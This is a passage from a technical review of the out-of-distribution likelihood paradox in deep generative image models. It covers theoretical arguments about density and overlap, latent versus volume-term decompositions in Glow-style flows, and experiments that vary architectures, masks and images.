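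The argument proves that high density is not guaranteed to mark familiar images. It does not explain why simple images consistently get higher density in pixel coordinates, which nearly all the experiments use. It also applies less directly to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, because relabelling discrete images does not change their probabilities. Yet PixelCNN also assigns higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, but they point out that the probabilities also depend on which inputs are treated as identical.

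### What maximum likelihood leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues prove, without changing coordinates, that fitting the training images does not rule out high density on OOD images. For any bounded density p, any finite set of OOD images and any number c, there is another density p′ that equals p at every training image and is at least c at every OOD image in the set.

The proof constructs p′ by first placing a small ball around each training image. Because p has an upper limit, we can shrink these balls until their total probability under p is at most one half. Inside them, p′ equals p. We then place balls with a total volume of 1/(2c) around the OOD images and spread the remaining probability evenly over them. That probability is at least one half, so the density there is at least c. Everywhere else, p′ is zero.

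p′ would be a terrible model. At least half of its samples would be near copies of the OOD images, and it would give no density to most new images from the training source. A milder version avoids both faults by scaling p down by one part in a million everywhere and concentrating the freed probability in much smaller balls around the OOD images. The density at those images can be just as high, while the log-likelihood of each familiar image falls by only a millionth of a nat. Testing on held-out images would not reveal the difference either.

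Kirichenko and colleagues imagine two models of celebrity portraits, each uniform over a region of the same volume. The first region contains the portraits and slightly noisy or brightened versions of them. The second contains all smooth, structured images, including house numbers, but no noisy portraits. Because both models give the training portraits the same density, only inductive bias determines which one training will find. Kirichenko and colleagues compare the first model to a person's idea of the dataset and the second to what a flow learns.

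### If the two kinds of image do not overlap

The proposition shows that a model can make this error, but not that high density on house numbers is an error. Zhang and colleagues, who reject the typical-set explanation, argue that it is. They would not expect the source of CIFAR-10 to produce a house number even in infinitely many draws. If they are right, the correct density on house numbers is zero, and a correct model would separate the two datasets perfectly. Changing coordinates could not affect this, because stretching or squeezing a density of zero leaves it at zero.

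They also show that a small error can be enough to make OOD images score higher than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 OOD images. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the OOD images gives each of them a probability of 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ and each familiar image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. This raises the average negative log-likelihood of the familiar images, originally 13.82, by only about 0.01. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% is enough to make them score higher, and the average rises by only about 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues think smooth images may well form such a small set, since there are many more ways to make a textured image than a smooth one.

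"Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models" argues that overlap between the distributions of familiar and OOD images would have two implausible consequences. First, no detector could be perfect. This is not very troubling, because the overlap could be so slight that detectors would almost never make mistakes. Second, a wrong model could detect OOD images better than the right one. The paper demonstrates this by treating a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source and training a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but separated them better from CelebA portraits, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Since the experiment shows that this can happen when distributions overlap, it is not a reason to doubt that real ones do.

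Zhang and colleagues concede that the absence of overlap is "untestable". Le Lan and Dinh, who assume in their argument that density is positive everywhere, reply that adding any amount of Gaussian noise makes any two sets of images overlap.

But this reply establishes overlap only formally. Suppose every image that the source of CIFAR-10 can produce differs from a certain house number by at least 20 brightness levels in a typical pixel value, and we add noise with a standard deviation of one level. The true density at the house number is no longer zero, but it is still more than 800,000 bits below that of a typical noisy photograph. Glow assigns house numbers a log density about 3,300 bits higher than it assigns photographs. A correct model could do the same in pixel coordinates only if the source came very close to producing house numbers, which seems unlikely for a collection of animals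 and vehicles.

### Comparing OOD images with a model's own samples

Kamkari and colleagues also think that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, but they reject poor fit as the explanation. They argue that a model fits the distribution of its own samples by definition, so poor fit cannot affect a comparison between those samples and OOD images. Yet the flow and the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 both nearly always assign higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to their own samples.

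This result confirms that density can fail to mark familiar images even when the model exactly matches the distribution in question, but it does not show that the model is right about photographs. Zhang and colleagues claim that the model gives house numbers a higher density than the true source would, and treating the model as the true source assumes that this density is correct. The generated images also score lower than the test photographs, which is evidence that the model fits the photographs poorly.

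The failure on generated images also varies between models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, usually ranked its own samples above CelebA portraits (AUROC 0.96). Kamkari and colleagues' spline flow was trained on the same dataset but usually ranked its samples below the portraits (AUROC 0.239). Differences in how the two groups prepared the portraits may explain part of the gap.

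Kamkari and colleagues' explanation is that a model can be good overall and still be wrong in a region of tiny volume. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why a good generator can fail at detection. The two groups differ mainly over whether to call such a model poorly fitted.

### Density and the probability of being OOD

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, on which Kirichenko and Wilson also worked, criticizes the use of density from another direction. A detector needs the probability that an image is OOD, given what it looks like. By Bayes' rule, the odds of this are proportional to

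p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of familiar images. Even perfect knowledge of p(x) leaves the numerator unknown. The ratio also avoids Le Lan and Dinh's problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, familiar data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a Gaussian with variance 1, and only its mean μ can vary. The table shows how well the model fits the familiar data and how well its density detects the OOD data for different values of μ.

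| Model mean μ | Extra loss on familiar data (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| Towards −∞ | Unlimited | Approaches 0.921 |

The correct model gives −2 and 2 equal scores, although OOD data are far more common near 2, so it is not the best detector. Moving its mean to −1 worsens the fit but improves detection, while moving it to 1 worsens the fit by the same amount and reduces detection to guessing.

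Another example in the paper does not depend on coordinates. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and a model learns how common each breed is. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundredth as likely as each cat breed, so by the model's probabilities every dog is much more unusual than any cat. This difference is irrelevant to a user who wants to detect other animals, so the right level of detail depends on what the user means by OOD.

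The experiments with trained models also showed that a better fit does not always improve detection. Among RealNVPs of different sizes trained on CelebA, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was poor for the models with the worst likelihoods, but it eventually fell as likelihood improved. With a simpler model of the features that an image classifier computes from ImageNet photographs, deliberately worsening the fit steadily improved detection of photographs outside the ImageNet categories.

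The paper also tests a more modern model, the ImageNet diffusion transformer that did badly at detecting textures but reasonably well with plants and animals. It applies diffusion to a compressed version of each 256 by 256 pixel image, and its score was the diffusion loss, which approximates the ELBO. It could often reconstruct the texture photographs accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

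The failure on textures shows that a more modern model and a compressed representation do not by themselves remove the problem. It does not establish that density is the wrong quantity. The paper attributes the failure to inductive bias and compares it to the bias of flows toward low-level pixel correlations. Overlap with the training data is also more plausible here than for house numbers, since a collection as varied as ImageNet could well include close-ups of patterned surfaces.

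The paper argues that generative models are not a principled solution, because fitting the familiar data and detecting OOD data are different goals that can conflict. Zhang and colleagues agree that detection is impossible without some assumption about the OOD data. They prove that every score computed from the familiar distribution does no better than guessing on at least one OOD distribution. For example, one can move every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The moved samples look nothing like the originals, but their densities under the Gaussian have exactly the same distribution.

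They make different assumptions. Where familiar images have zero density, the odds that an image is OOD are infinite for any nonzero density of OOD images, so a detector would need only a correct p(x). The paper's objection therefore applies only where the distributions of familiar and OOD images overlap.

### What could tell the views apart

| Argument | What it assumes about overlap |
|---|---|
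| Le Lan and Dinh | The training source gives every possible image some density |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Nothing, as long as the OOD images are not in the training set |
| Zhang and colleagues | The two sources do not overlap |
| Kamkari and colleagues | Real familiar and OOD images do not overlap, but the model gives density to both |
| One-dimensional example of 2025 | The two sources overlap |

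To settle this question, we would need to know the true density of the training source at an OOD image, which nobody knows for photographs. The absence of house numbers from CIFAR-10 shows only that its source rarely produces them. A source could give house numbers high density and still almost never produce one.

Retraining also leaves the question open. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the models could then separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, in either direction. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found no loss of likelihood on familiar images. A model can therefore fit CIFAR-10 equally well without favouring house numbers. But this would be true even if the correct density at house numbers were high, as long as they took up so little volume that their total probability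 was negligible.

Better fit has not eliminated SVHN's advantage either. The PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh fitted CIFAR-10 much better than the four-layer VAE of Havtorn and colleagues, but it still gave SVHN an advantage of 0.99 bits per dimension, compared with 1.12 for the VAE. The advantage could still be an estimation error. Correcting such an error would hardly change the average score, so training could leave it in place even as models improve. In 2026, Kim and Yoon still cite the argument that a perfect model could show the paradox, and Bomatter and colleagues list the explanations based on probability mass and on low-level features side by side.

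Researchers could test this more cleanly with an artificial source of images whose density is known. They could train a model on its samples and compare the true and learned densities of OOD images. If only the learned density were high, the model would be wrong. If both were high, the mistake would be expecting OOD images to have low density. The closest experiment so far is by Lu, Hao and Chen, who trained models on a single complex image. The correct density of every other image was then zero, so the high density that Glow still gave to simple images was an estimation error, though this is an extreme case.

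## Whether the excess comes from the latents or from the change of volume

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent-density term and a volume term, so the excess likelihood of house numbers must come from one or both. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the shallow latents of all natural images cluster near zero, which points to the latent term. In Kirichenko and colleagues' account, the excess seems to come from the volume term, because coupling layers give higher likelihood to images whose pixels are easy to predict.

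The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives a general form of the first idea. An OOD image can lie closer to the peak of the density than familiar images do, and it scores higher if it is closer in the low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood. The Gaussian fitted to rough pixel pairs is an example. A flow could reproduce it by taking each pair's sum and difference and dividing each by its standard deviation over the rough pairs. The volume term would then be the same for every pair, so the smooth pairs' entire advantage of 0.64 nats would come from their smaller latents. These would have mean squares of 0.53 and 0.20, compared with 1 for rough pairs. Small latents can therefore produce the paradox, but this example does not show that they do so in Glow.

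### How much near-zero latents can add

As calculated earlier, near-zero shallow latents can add at most 0.54 bits per dimension in a three-scale Glow with a fixed standard Gaussian, or 0.72 bits for each shallow latent. The gain is limited because the Gaussian is densest at zero.

The Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on Tiny averaged 2.34 bits per dimension on SVHN and 3.41 on CIFAR-10, the same gap of 1.07 as in the first reports. Near-zero shallow latents would again account for only half of this gap. Setting the final scale's latents to zero as well would raise the limit to 0.72, which would still leave 0.35 unexplained.

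This calculation uses published averages, not measurements of the latents, and assumes that the latents of CIFAR-10 images have a mean square of about 1. If it were larger, the latents could explain more of the higher likelihood of house numbers. The shallow latents could explain the whole gap only if their mean square on CIFAR-10 were about 2.

### Why training pushes the mean square to one

An earlier example showed that a flow gains likelihood by doubling latents whose standard deviation is only 0.5. More generally, if a flow multiplies latents with mean square m by a constant a, the part of the average log-likelihood that depends on a is

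log a − ½ a²m

per latent, which is highest when a² = 1/m. The mean square after rescaling is then a²m = 1, however smooth the training images are. Glow can make this adjustment for each channel through its 1 × 1 convolutions and the constant parts of its coupling layers' scales and shifts.

A flow that leaves the mean square of its latents at m instead of 1 loses ½ (m − 1 − log m) nats per latent. For example, if the shallow latents had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images, the loss would be 0.34 bits per dimension over the whole image. The improvement from Real NVP to Glow on CIFAR-10 was only 0.14 bits per dimension. Training is unlikely to leave so large a loss when rescaling the latents would remove it, although penalties on large weights could leave the latents somewhat too small.

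We can use the same formula to check the assumption about CIFAR-10. When Schirrmeister and colleagues continued training the Tiny model on CIFAR-10, its score improved from 3.41 to 3.36 bits per dimension. If the whole improvement came from correcting shallow latents that were too large, their mean square was about 1.5 before the extra training. That would raise the limit on what near-zero shallow latents could add from 0.54 to 0.81 bits per dimension, still well below 1.07.

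The derivation fixes only an average over the training images, so images of house numbers could still have smaller latents than photographs. But the mean square of the latents should be close to 1 for both new photographs and generated images. Any large difference in likelihood between them must therefore come from the volume term, which means the flow stretches space less around its own samples than around real photographs.

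The reason is unclear, and the difference may not be general. The Glow model that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath used as an artificial source averaged 3.45 bits per dimension on its own samples, about the same as other Glow models average on real CIFAR-10 images.

### Flows that predict the spread of their latents

The limit does not apply to versions of Glow that predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each shallow latent from the later ones. The log-density of a latent z is then

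−0.92 − log σ − ½ ((z − μ)/σ)²

which has no upper limit as σ shrinks. With σ = 0.01, a latent exactly at its predicted mean scores 3.69 nats. In such a flow, tightly clustered latents could account for a gap of any size.

However, an ordinary coupling layer can make the same adjustment, which moves −log σ into the volume term without changing the density of the image. Whether the excess comes from the latents therefore depends partly on which term −log σ is counted in, and the question has a definite answer only once the latent distribution is fixed.

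### The two terms in Glow

Nalisnick and colleagues measured the two terms separately for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using a fixed Gaussian with variance 1 for the latents. The latent-density term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, so SVHN's higher likelihood did not come from house numbers having latents unusually close to zero. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN and accounted for more than all of its advantage. They reported these results only as histograms, so the exact contributions are unknown.

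A rough calculation is possible for the uniform grey image, which scored 0.589 bits per dimension, 2.88 lower than the average CIFAR-10 test image. If the photographs' latents had a mean square of 1, latents at exactly zero could account for at most 0.72 of that difference. The remaining 2.15 or more would have to come from the volume term.

In an ordinary Glow, the excess likelihood comes from the volume term. But a Glow with additive coupling, whose volume term is constant, also assigns higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, so its excess must come from the latents.

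If the training images' latents have a mean square of 1, the limit on the latents means that no image in a constant-volume flow can outscore the training average by more than 0.72 bits per dimension. SVHN's advantage would then have to be smaller than the 1.07 it has in an ordinary Glow, and a grey image's advantage would have to shrink to a quarter or less of its size in Glow. The published histogram shows that SVHN scores higher but gives no averages to test this.

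Nalisnick and colleagues were also suspicious of the volume term because it rewards a flow for making its latents sensitive to small changes in the image, whereas many other training methods penalize such sensitivity to make networks more robust. They noticed that the official Glow code restricts the scales in its coupling layers to values below one, so those layers can only shrink volumes. According to their paper, this restriction does not resolve the paradox, which is unsurprising because the ranking depends on how the volume term differs between images, not on its sign.

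### Simple images in five kinds of flow

Osada and colleagues tested whether simple images in general have latents in denser regions. They used five flows, either training them on CIFAR-10 or taking existing ones: Glow, a constant-volume Glow, the residual flows iResNet and ResFlow, and IDF, which maps integers to integers and has a volume term of zero. The residual flows limit how strongly the network can stretch distances.

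The experiment used two sets of images with controlled complexity, measured by compressed file size. One set contained random noise averaged over blocks of increasing size. The other contained 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, simplified by the same averaging or made more complex with small patches of weak noise.

Simpler images had shorter latent vectors in all five flows and on both sets. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, simpler images also had larger volume terms. Both terms therefore favour simple images, and how much each contributes depends on the architecture. The latent-density term responded least to complexity in Glow, more in the residual flows, and most in the two flows with a fixed volume term. This fits the results from the constant-volume Glow, where the volume term could not contribute and the excess appeared in the latent density instead.

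The house numbers in SVHN fit the pattern less well, since their latent vectors are about as long as those of CIFAR-10 images. In Glow, how far a vector's length was from the usual 55.4 separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 0.479, but it separated single-colour images from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Osada and colleagues suggest that a flow tends to place unfamiliar images farther out, that simplicity pulls them inwards, and that the two effects happen to cancel for SVHN. This could be true, but nobody can observe where a house number would have landed if it were not simple.

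These lengths also limit how much likelihood an image can gain from its shallow latents. The log-density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the sum of the squared latents, which is about 3,072 for a vector of length 55.4. Suppose a house number's 2,304 shallow latents had a standard deviation of 0.5. Their log-density would be 864 nats higher than with a standard deviation of 1. But to keep the total length at 55.4, the 768 final latents would need a mean square of 3.25, which would lower their log-density by the same amount. House numbers could therefore have near-zero shallow latents without any overall gain in likelihood from them. This would help explain why the final scale alone ranks CIFAR-10 above SVHN.

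Osada and colleagues support their hypothesis with an inequality:

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P) ≤ C₁ · exp(C)

Here C is the compressed size of the image per pixel value, C₁ is a constant, and L is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances in a small region around the image. P is the probability that latents from this region lie within a distance ε of the image's own. For a simple image, the right-hand side is small, so P must be close to 1 or L must be large. P measures how closely the region's latents cluster around the image's own, not how far they are from zero, so a high P does not imply that they lie in a dense part of the Gaussian, although Osada and colleagues take it to.

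Their experiment on this inequality is better evidence for the volume term. They took noise images of six levels of complexity, moved the latents of each by small random steps, and measured how much the images changed. Simpler images changed less. If a step in the latents barely changes an image, the flow must stretch space strongly around that image in most directions when it maps images to latents, which makes the volume term large.

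They also built a detector that combined compressed file size with latent length. Using Glow, it separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.915. But file size alone did about as well in tests by Serrà and colleagues, so we can learn little about the latents from the detector's success on this pair.

### Latents of ordinary length with an unusual pattern

The latents of OOD images can be unusual in ways that do not affect the latent-density term. Wang and colleagues give the example of a vector that has the usual length but repeats the same two values throughout.

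Bomatter and colleagues base a detector on this idea, using the flow-matching models described earlier. A model that fits its training source perfectly turns new images from that source into independent Gaussian numbers, however much it stretches space along the way. A single image's 3,072 latents can therefore be treated as a sample and tested statistically. The Anderson–Darling test compares their distribution with the standard Gaussian and responds to a wrong mean, spread or shape. A second test looks for repeating patterns by comparing the strengths of different frequencies in the latents. They rank both results against those of held-out familiar images and use the higher rank as the score.

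The table compares the AUROC of this score with those of three others. Typicality measures how far an image's likelihood is from the training average. DoSE (density of states estimation) measures how usual an image's likelihood, latent-density term and volume term each are.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Tests on latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
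| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

For the CIFAR-10 model, DoSE performs barely better than typicality, although it uses both terms of the likelihood as well as their sum. The tests on the latents perform much better, so the latents contain information about unfamiliarity that is missing from the latent-density term. This is compatible with Osada and colleagues' conclusion that the term is untrustworthy, because the term depends only on the length of the latent vector.

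The kind of irregularity matters for the near-zero explanation. OOD images that failed the pattern test had strong checkerboard patterns in their latents, which need not involve small values. Images that failed the Anderson–Darling test had large plain backgrounds that remained visible in the latents. Plain backgrounds in CIFAR-10 images also remained visible, so the model does not turn even familiar ones into proper Gaussian noise. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network's architecture is responsible. The latents in those areas might be close to zero, but they could also be nearly constant at some other value, and the paper does not report their mean squares. Either way, early splitting cannot be the cause, because all latents in this kind of flow pass through the whole network.

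On the 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, the latent tests averaged an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood and 0.78 for DoSE. They did worst, at 0.60, on reduced contrast, which raises the likelihood more than any other damage. If that rise came from much smaller latents, the Anderson–Darling test should have detected them more easily. The weak result suggests that much of the rise comes from the volume term, although familiar images may vary so much in the spread of their latents that the test would miss a moderate shrinkage.

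### Measuring both terms at each scale

Schirrmeister et al. measured each scale's contribution to the likelihood but did not separate the latent term from the volume term. Nalisnick et al. and Osada et al. separated the terms but not the scales. No published experiment appears to have separated both, which a decisive test of the near-zero explanation requires. Such a test would involve training a three-scale Glow on CIFAR-10 with a fixed standard Gaussian prior, then recording the mean square of the latents and the volume term at each scale. The table gives the mean square that each explanation predicts for the shallow latents.

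| Explanation | New CIFAR-10 images | House numbers | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All natural images have near-zero shallow latents | Well below 1 | Well below 1 | 1 |
| Only images simpler than the training set do | About 1 | Well below 1 | 1 |
| The excess comes from the volume term | About 1 | About 1 | 1 |

The derivation above counts against the first row. It cannot decide between the other two, and the true answer may lie between them.

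An experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues could also provide evidence. They kept an image's final-scale latents fixed and adjusted the shallow ones to maximize the likelihood, which preserved the overall shape but blurred the fine detail. If only the latent-density term mattered, the adjusted latents would all have ended at zero. Latents far from zero would mean that the volume term raised the likelihood by more than the latent-density term lowered it. The paper shows the resulting images but does not report the latents.

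The volume terms of Glow's separate scales are hard to compare. If the first scale doubles the values it passes on and the second halves them, the image's density does not change, but some of the volume term moves from the second scale to the first. *Wavelet Flow* (2020) introduced a design that would make the comparison easier. Each scale models only the detail it adds to a coarser version of the image, and the model provides a density for the image at every scale.

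Synthetic data would also help, because its correct density is known. In *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, de Bruin (2024) trained plain coupling flows on Gaussian data and tested them on nearly 300 other distributions. The flows reproduced the abnormal likelihoods without splitting latents at several scales. A linear map with a constant volume term can represent Gaussian data perfectly, so fitting the data does not require the volume to vary. Recording the latent and volume terms in these flows would show whether a trained flow still puts the excess in the volume term.

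## Whether the cause is the network or the images

In an ordinary Glow, images of house numbers gain likelihood through the volume term, but this does not explain why the network stretches space so strongly around them. The network's design might favour local detail whatever the data. Or the cause might be the images, since house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles, and many density models would assign higher likelihood to smoother images. Experiments that change the network and keep the images, or the reverse, can help separate these explanations, though most change more than one thing at once.

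### Glow without convolution

Schirrmeister and colleagues built a Glow without convolution. Each scale flattens the array into a vector and passes it through fully connected layers. These layers give every value its own weights, so the design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. They kept the three scales and the early splitting of latents. The table compares the two versions on greyscale images.

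| | Convolutional Glow | Fully connected Glow |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, FashionMNIST against MNIST | 15% | 81% |
| Bits per dimension on FashionMNIST | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Correlation between the likelihoods of the FashionMNIST and MNIST models | 0.85 | −0.2 |

The images and the training objective are the same in both columns, so simplicity alone does not guarantee digits a high likelihood. But the networks differ in more than convolution. The fully connected Glow has 8 flow steps per scale instead of 32, and it mixes values with random matrices that stay fixed during training. It also needs about two thirds more bits per image. A model that has learned so little about how pixels depend on each other would assign little extra likelihood to images with predictable pixels, so the better ranking may be a side effect of the poor fit.

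The position of bright pixels may matter too. Clothing usually fills the middle of a FashionMNIST image, and a network with separate weights for each pixel can easily learn to assign high likelihood to bright values there. The black areas around a digit's strokes would then lower the image's likelihood. The Gaussian that Just and Ghosal fitted to FashionMNIST also had separate parameters for each pixel, and reached a similar AUROC of 0.865.

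Removing convolution probably does not help with colour photographs. The likelihoods from a fully connected Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.86 with those from the convolutional Glow, whose AUROC against SVHN was only 8.8%. Schirrmeister and colleagues give no AUROC for the fully connected Glow, but if they computed the correlation over the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images together, that model's AUROC must have been below about 40%.

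*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* tests this more directly by training a fully connected RealNVP on 1,024 principal components of each photograph, which are weighted sums of all its pixel values. The AUROC was 0.126 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.160 for CelebA against SVHN. The earlier result with independent components was similar. The paradox therefore occurs in colour photographs even without a convolutional network.

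### Making it harder to copy neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the paradox to coupling layers that copy neighbouring pixels or pass information to each other. To test this, they trained RealNVPs of the same size with the checkerboard and horizontal masks described earlier and a third, the cycle-mask. The horizontal mask prevents layers from copying neighbouring pixels but still lets them pass information to each other. The cycle-mask divides the image into quadrants, and each layer changes one quadrant using only the quadrant before it in the cycle, so information about a quadrant has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quadrant.

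A separate experiment narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers, so that all information had to pass through a bottleneck of 10 to 100 numbers for FashionMNIST, or 30 to 150 for CelebA. The table shows which dataset received the higher average likelihood.

| Change to RealNVP | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST | SVHN |
| Horizontal mask | MNIST, by less | SVHN, by less |
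| Cycle-mask | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |
| Bottleneck | FashionMNIST | SVHN, slightly |

The bottleneck result on FashionMNIST is more informative because the likelihood of digits fell as the bottleneck narrowed, while that of clothing stayed the same. The improvement therefore didn't come from a generally worse fit, which is the main doubt about the fully connected Glow. With a bottleneck of only 10 numbers, the middle layers' predictions for a handwritten digit began to look like clothing, because these networks could no longer reproduce whatever they received and relied instead on what they had learned from the training set.

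On CelebA, the same changes reduced SVHN's advantage but didn't remove it. Either enough copying remained to preserve some of the advantage, or smooth images also gain likelihood in some other way. The published histograms don't show which explanation is correct.

The choice of activation function, the simple nonlinear function between a network's layers, can also affect detection. The tabular study trained flows on 10,000 samples from a Gaussian and tested them against a Gaussian with a different mean but the same entropy, so neither dataset was simpler. With activations similar to ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the AUROC fell towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions rose into the thousands. It did not fall with hyperbolic tangent activations. When the two means were swapped, the AUROC was 1 in most cases. The network clearly makes a difference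 here, but the flows that did poorly failed to separate the datasets rather than giving the out-of-distribution data higher likelihood. They may also have been hard to train with as many as 15,000 dimensions and only 10,000 samples.

### Other kinds of model

Continuous flows, which include the flow-matching models described earlier, have no coupling layers and no masks. In *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows*, Voleti, Oberman and colleagues (2021) trained such flows on CIFAR-10 at one, two and three resolutions. In the multi-resolution versions, one flow models a coarse image and the rest add the missing detail. The AUROCs against SVHN were 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, compared with 0.08 for Glow. Single-colour images scored highest and random pixels lowest, as in Glow.

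PixelCNN++, which is not a flow, had an AUROC of 12.6% on the same pair in Schirrmeister and colleagues' tests. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, Cai and Li (2022) reported 12.9% for PixelCNN++ and 8.1% for a VAE. So all these kinds of model assign higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images in a large majority of comparisons.

Results differ more between models on greyscale images. Cai and Li's VAE trained on FashionMNIST still scored MNIST too high, with an AUROC of 0.165. But it detected Omniglot characters perfectly and single-colour images with an AUROC of 0.938, although both kinds of image are very simple. The flow discussed earlier ranked Omniglot far above FashionMNIST, while the diffusion model ranked it below.

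The VAE's design may explain the difference. It has to reconstruct the whole image from a code of 100 numbers, and it cannot use one pixel to predict the next. If the code cannot describe an unfamiliar shape, the likelihood falls even if the image is smooth. The bottleneck in RealNVP has a similar effect.

Recent flows use transformers in place of convolution. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TarFlow, which improved on the best previous likelihoods by a large margin. *Flowing Backwards* (2025) describes TarFlow as a stack of autoregressive blocks that each process the image in a different order. A transformer predicts a shift and a scale for each part of the image from the parts before it. The model is trained on images with added noise.

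It is unclear whether anyone has tested TarFlow for the paradox. If convolution's bias toward nearby pixels were the main cause, the effect should be weaker in TarFlow, because a transformer can use distant parts of the image as easily as close ones. But TarFlow still gains likelihood by predicting values with a small margin of error, as a coupling layer does, and flat regions allow the smallest margins. The iGPT results also suggest that the paradox would persist, since that transformer assigned higher likelihood to simple images even after training on a single complex one. The added noise makes the outcome harder to predict, because it limits how small the margins can become and so might reduce the advantage of smooth images.

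### Training a flow to reject images

A network might assign high likelihood to OOD images because it lacks the capacity to separate them from familiar ones. Kirichenko and colleagues ruled this out with the RealNVPs, mentioned earlier, that they trained to favour one dataset over another. These flows maximize

(average log p over training images) − (average log p over OOD images whose log p is above c)

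where c is a very low threshold. Once an OOD image falls below it, the flow gains nothing by lowering its likelihood further. Besides CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the flows clearly separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset of the pair they had to favour.

However, the flows had evidently learned some difference between the two datasets used in training, not a general description of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A flow that had learned to reject CelebA portraits still assigned SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one that had learned to reject SVHN still assigned CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

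A model trained to reject more varied images learns to reject more kinds of images. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 Glow to reject images from Tiny, the large and varied collection. For each Tiny image, the extra term penalized the CIFAR-10 model unless it gave the image a lower likelihood than a second Glow trained on Tiny did. The table shows the AUROC of the plain likelihood before and after this change.

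| OOD images | Ordinary training | With Tiny images to reject |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 84.9% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 94.9% |

The architecture is the same in both columns, so neither convolution nor coupling layers force a flow to assign high likelihood to images of house numbers. They influence how a flow scores unfamiliar images when the training objective does not include such images. This influence is a weaker kind of cause than a limit on what the network can represent, and it fits Kirichenko and colleagues' emphasis on inductive bias.

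### Editing the images

The opposite approach is to keep the trained network and alter the images. In the Fourier experiment described earlier, Glow's likelihood depended on the image that supplied the amplitudes and was almost unrelated to the one that supplied the phases. Schirrmeister and colleagues took this as evidence that low-level features dominate the likelihood regardless of what the image shows.

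The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not isolate the effect of high frequencies. It exchanged the amplitudes at all frequencies together, so the mixed image took its coarse variation and fine detail from the same source. The image's total contrast also came from that source, because the squared amplitudes add up to the image's variance. A low likelihood could in principle come from the amplitudes at any frequency.

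The linear denoiser discussed earlier is equivalent to a Gaussian whose log-density depends only on the size of each Fourier component relative to its variance in the training images. Phases do not affect this density, so an image given another image's amplitudes would get exactly that image's likelihood, even without a network. The Gaussian is especially sensitive to small changes at high frequencies, but the Fourier experiment did not measure whether Glow is too. Exchanging only the amplitudes above some cutoff, then only those below it, would test this more directly. For now, the stronger evidence for the role of high frequencies is that blurring, which selectively removes fine detail, raises the likelihood.

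Voleti and colleagues changed the layout of images instead of their frequencies. They cut CIFAR-10 test images into square patches, shuffled the patches, and scored the results with their continuous flows. When the patches were large, the likelihood stayed close to that of the intact images. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels keep about 90% of neighbouring pairs together, so a model that depends mainly on such pairs should lower its score only slightly. Yet these images are badly scrambled. On a standard measure of distance from the training images, they scored 101, compared with 3 for the intact ones.

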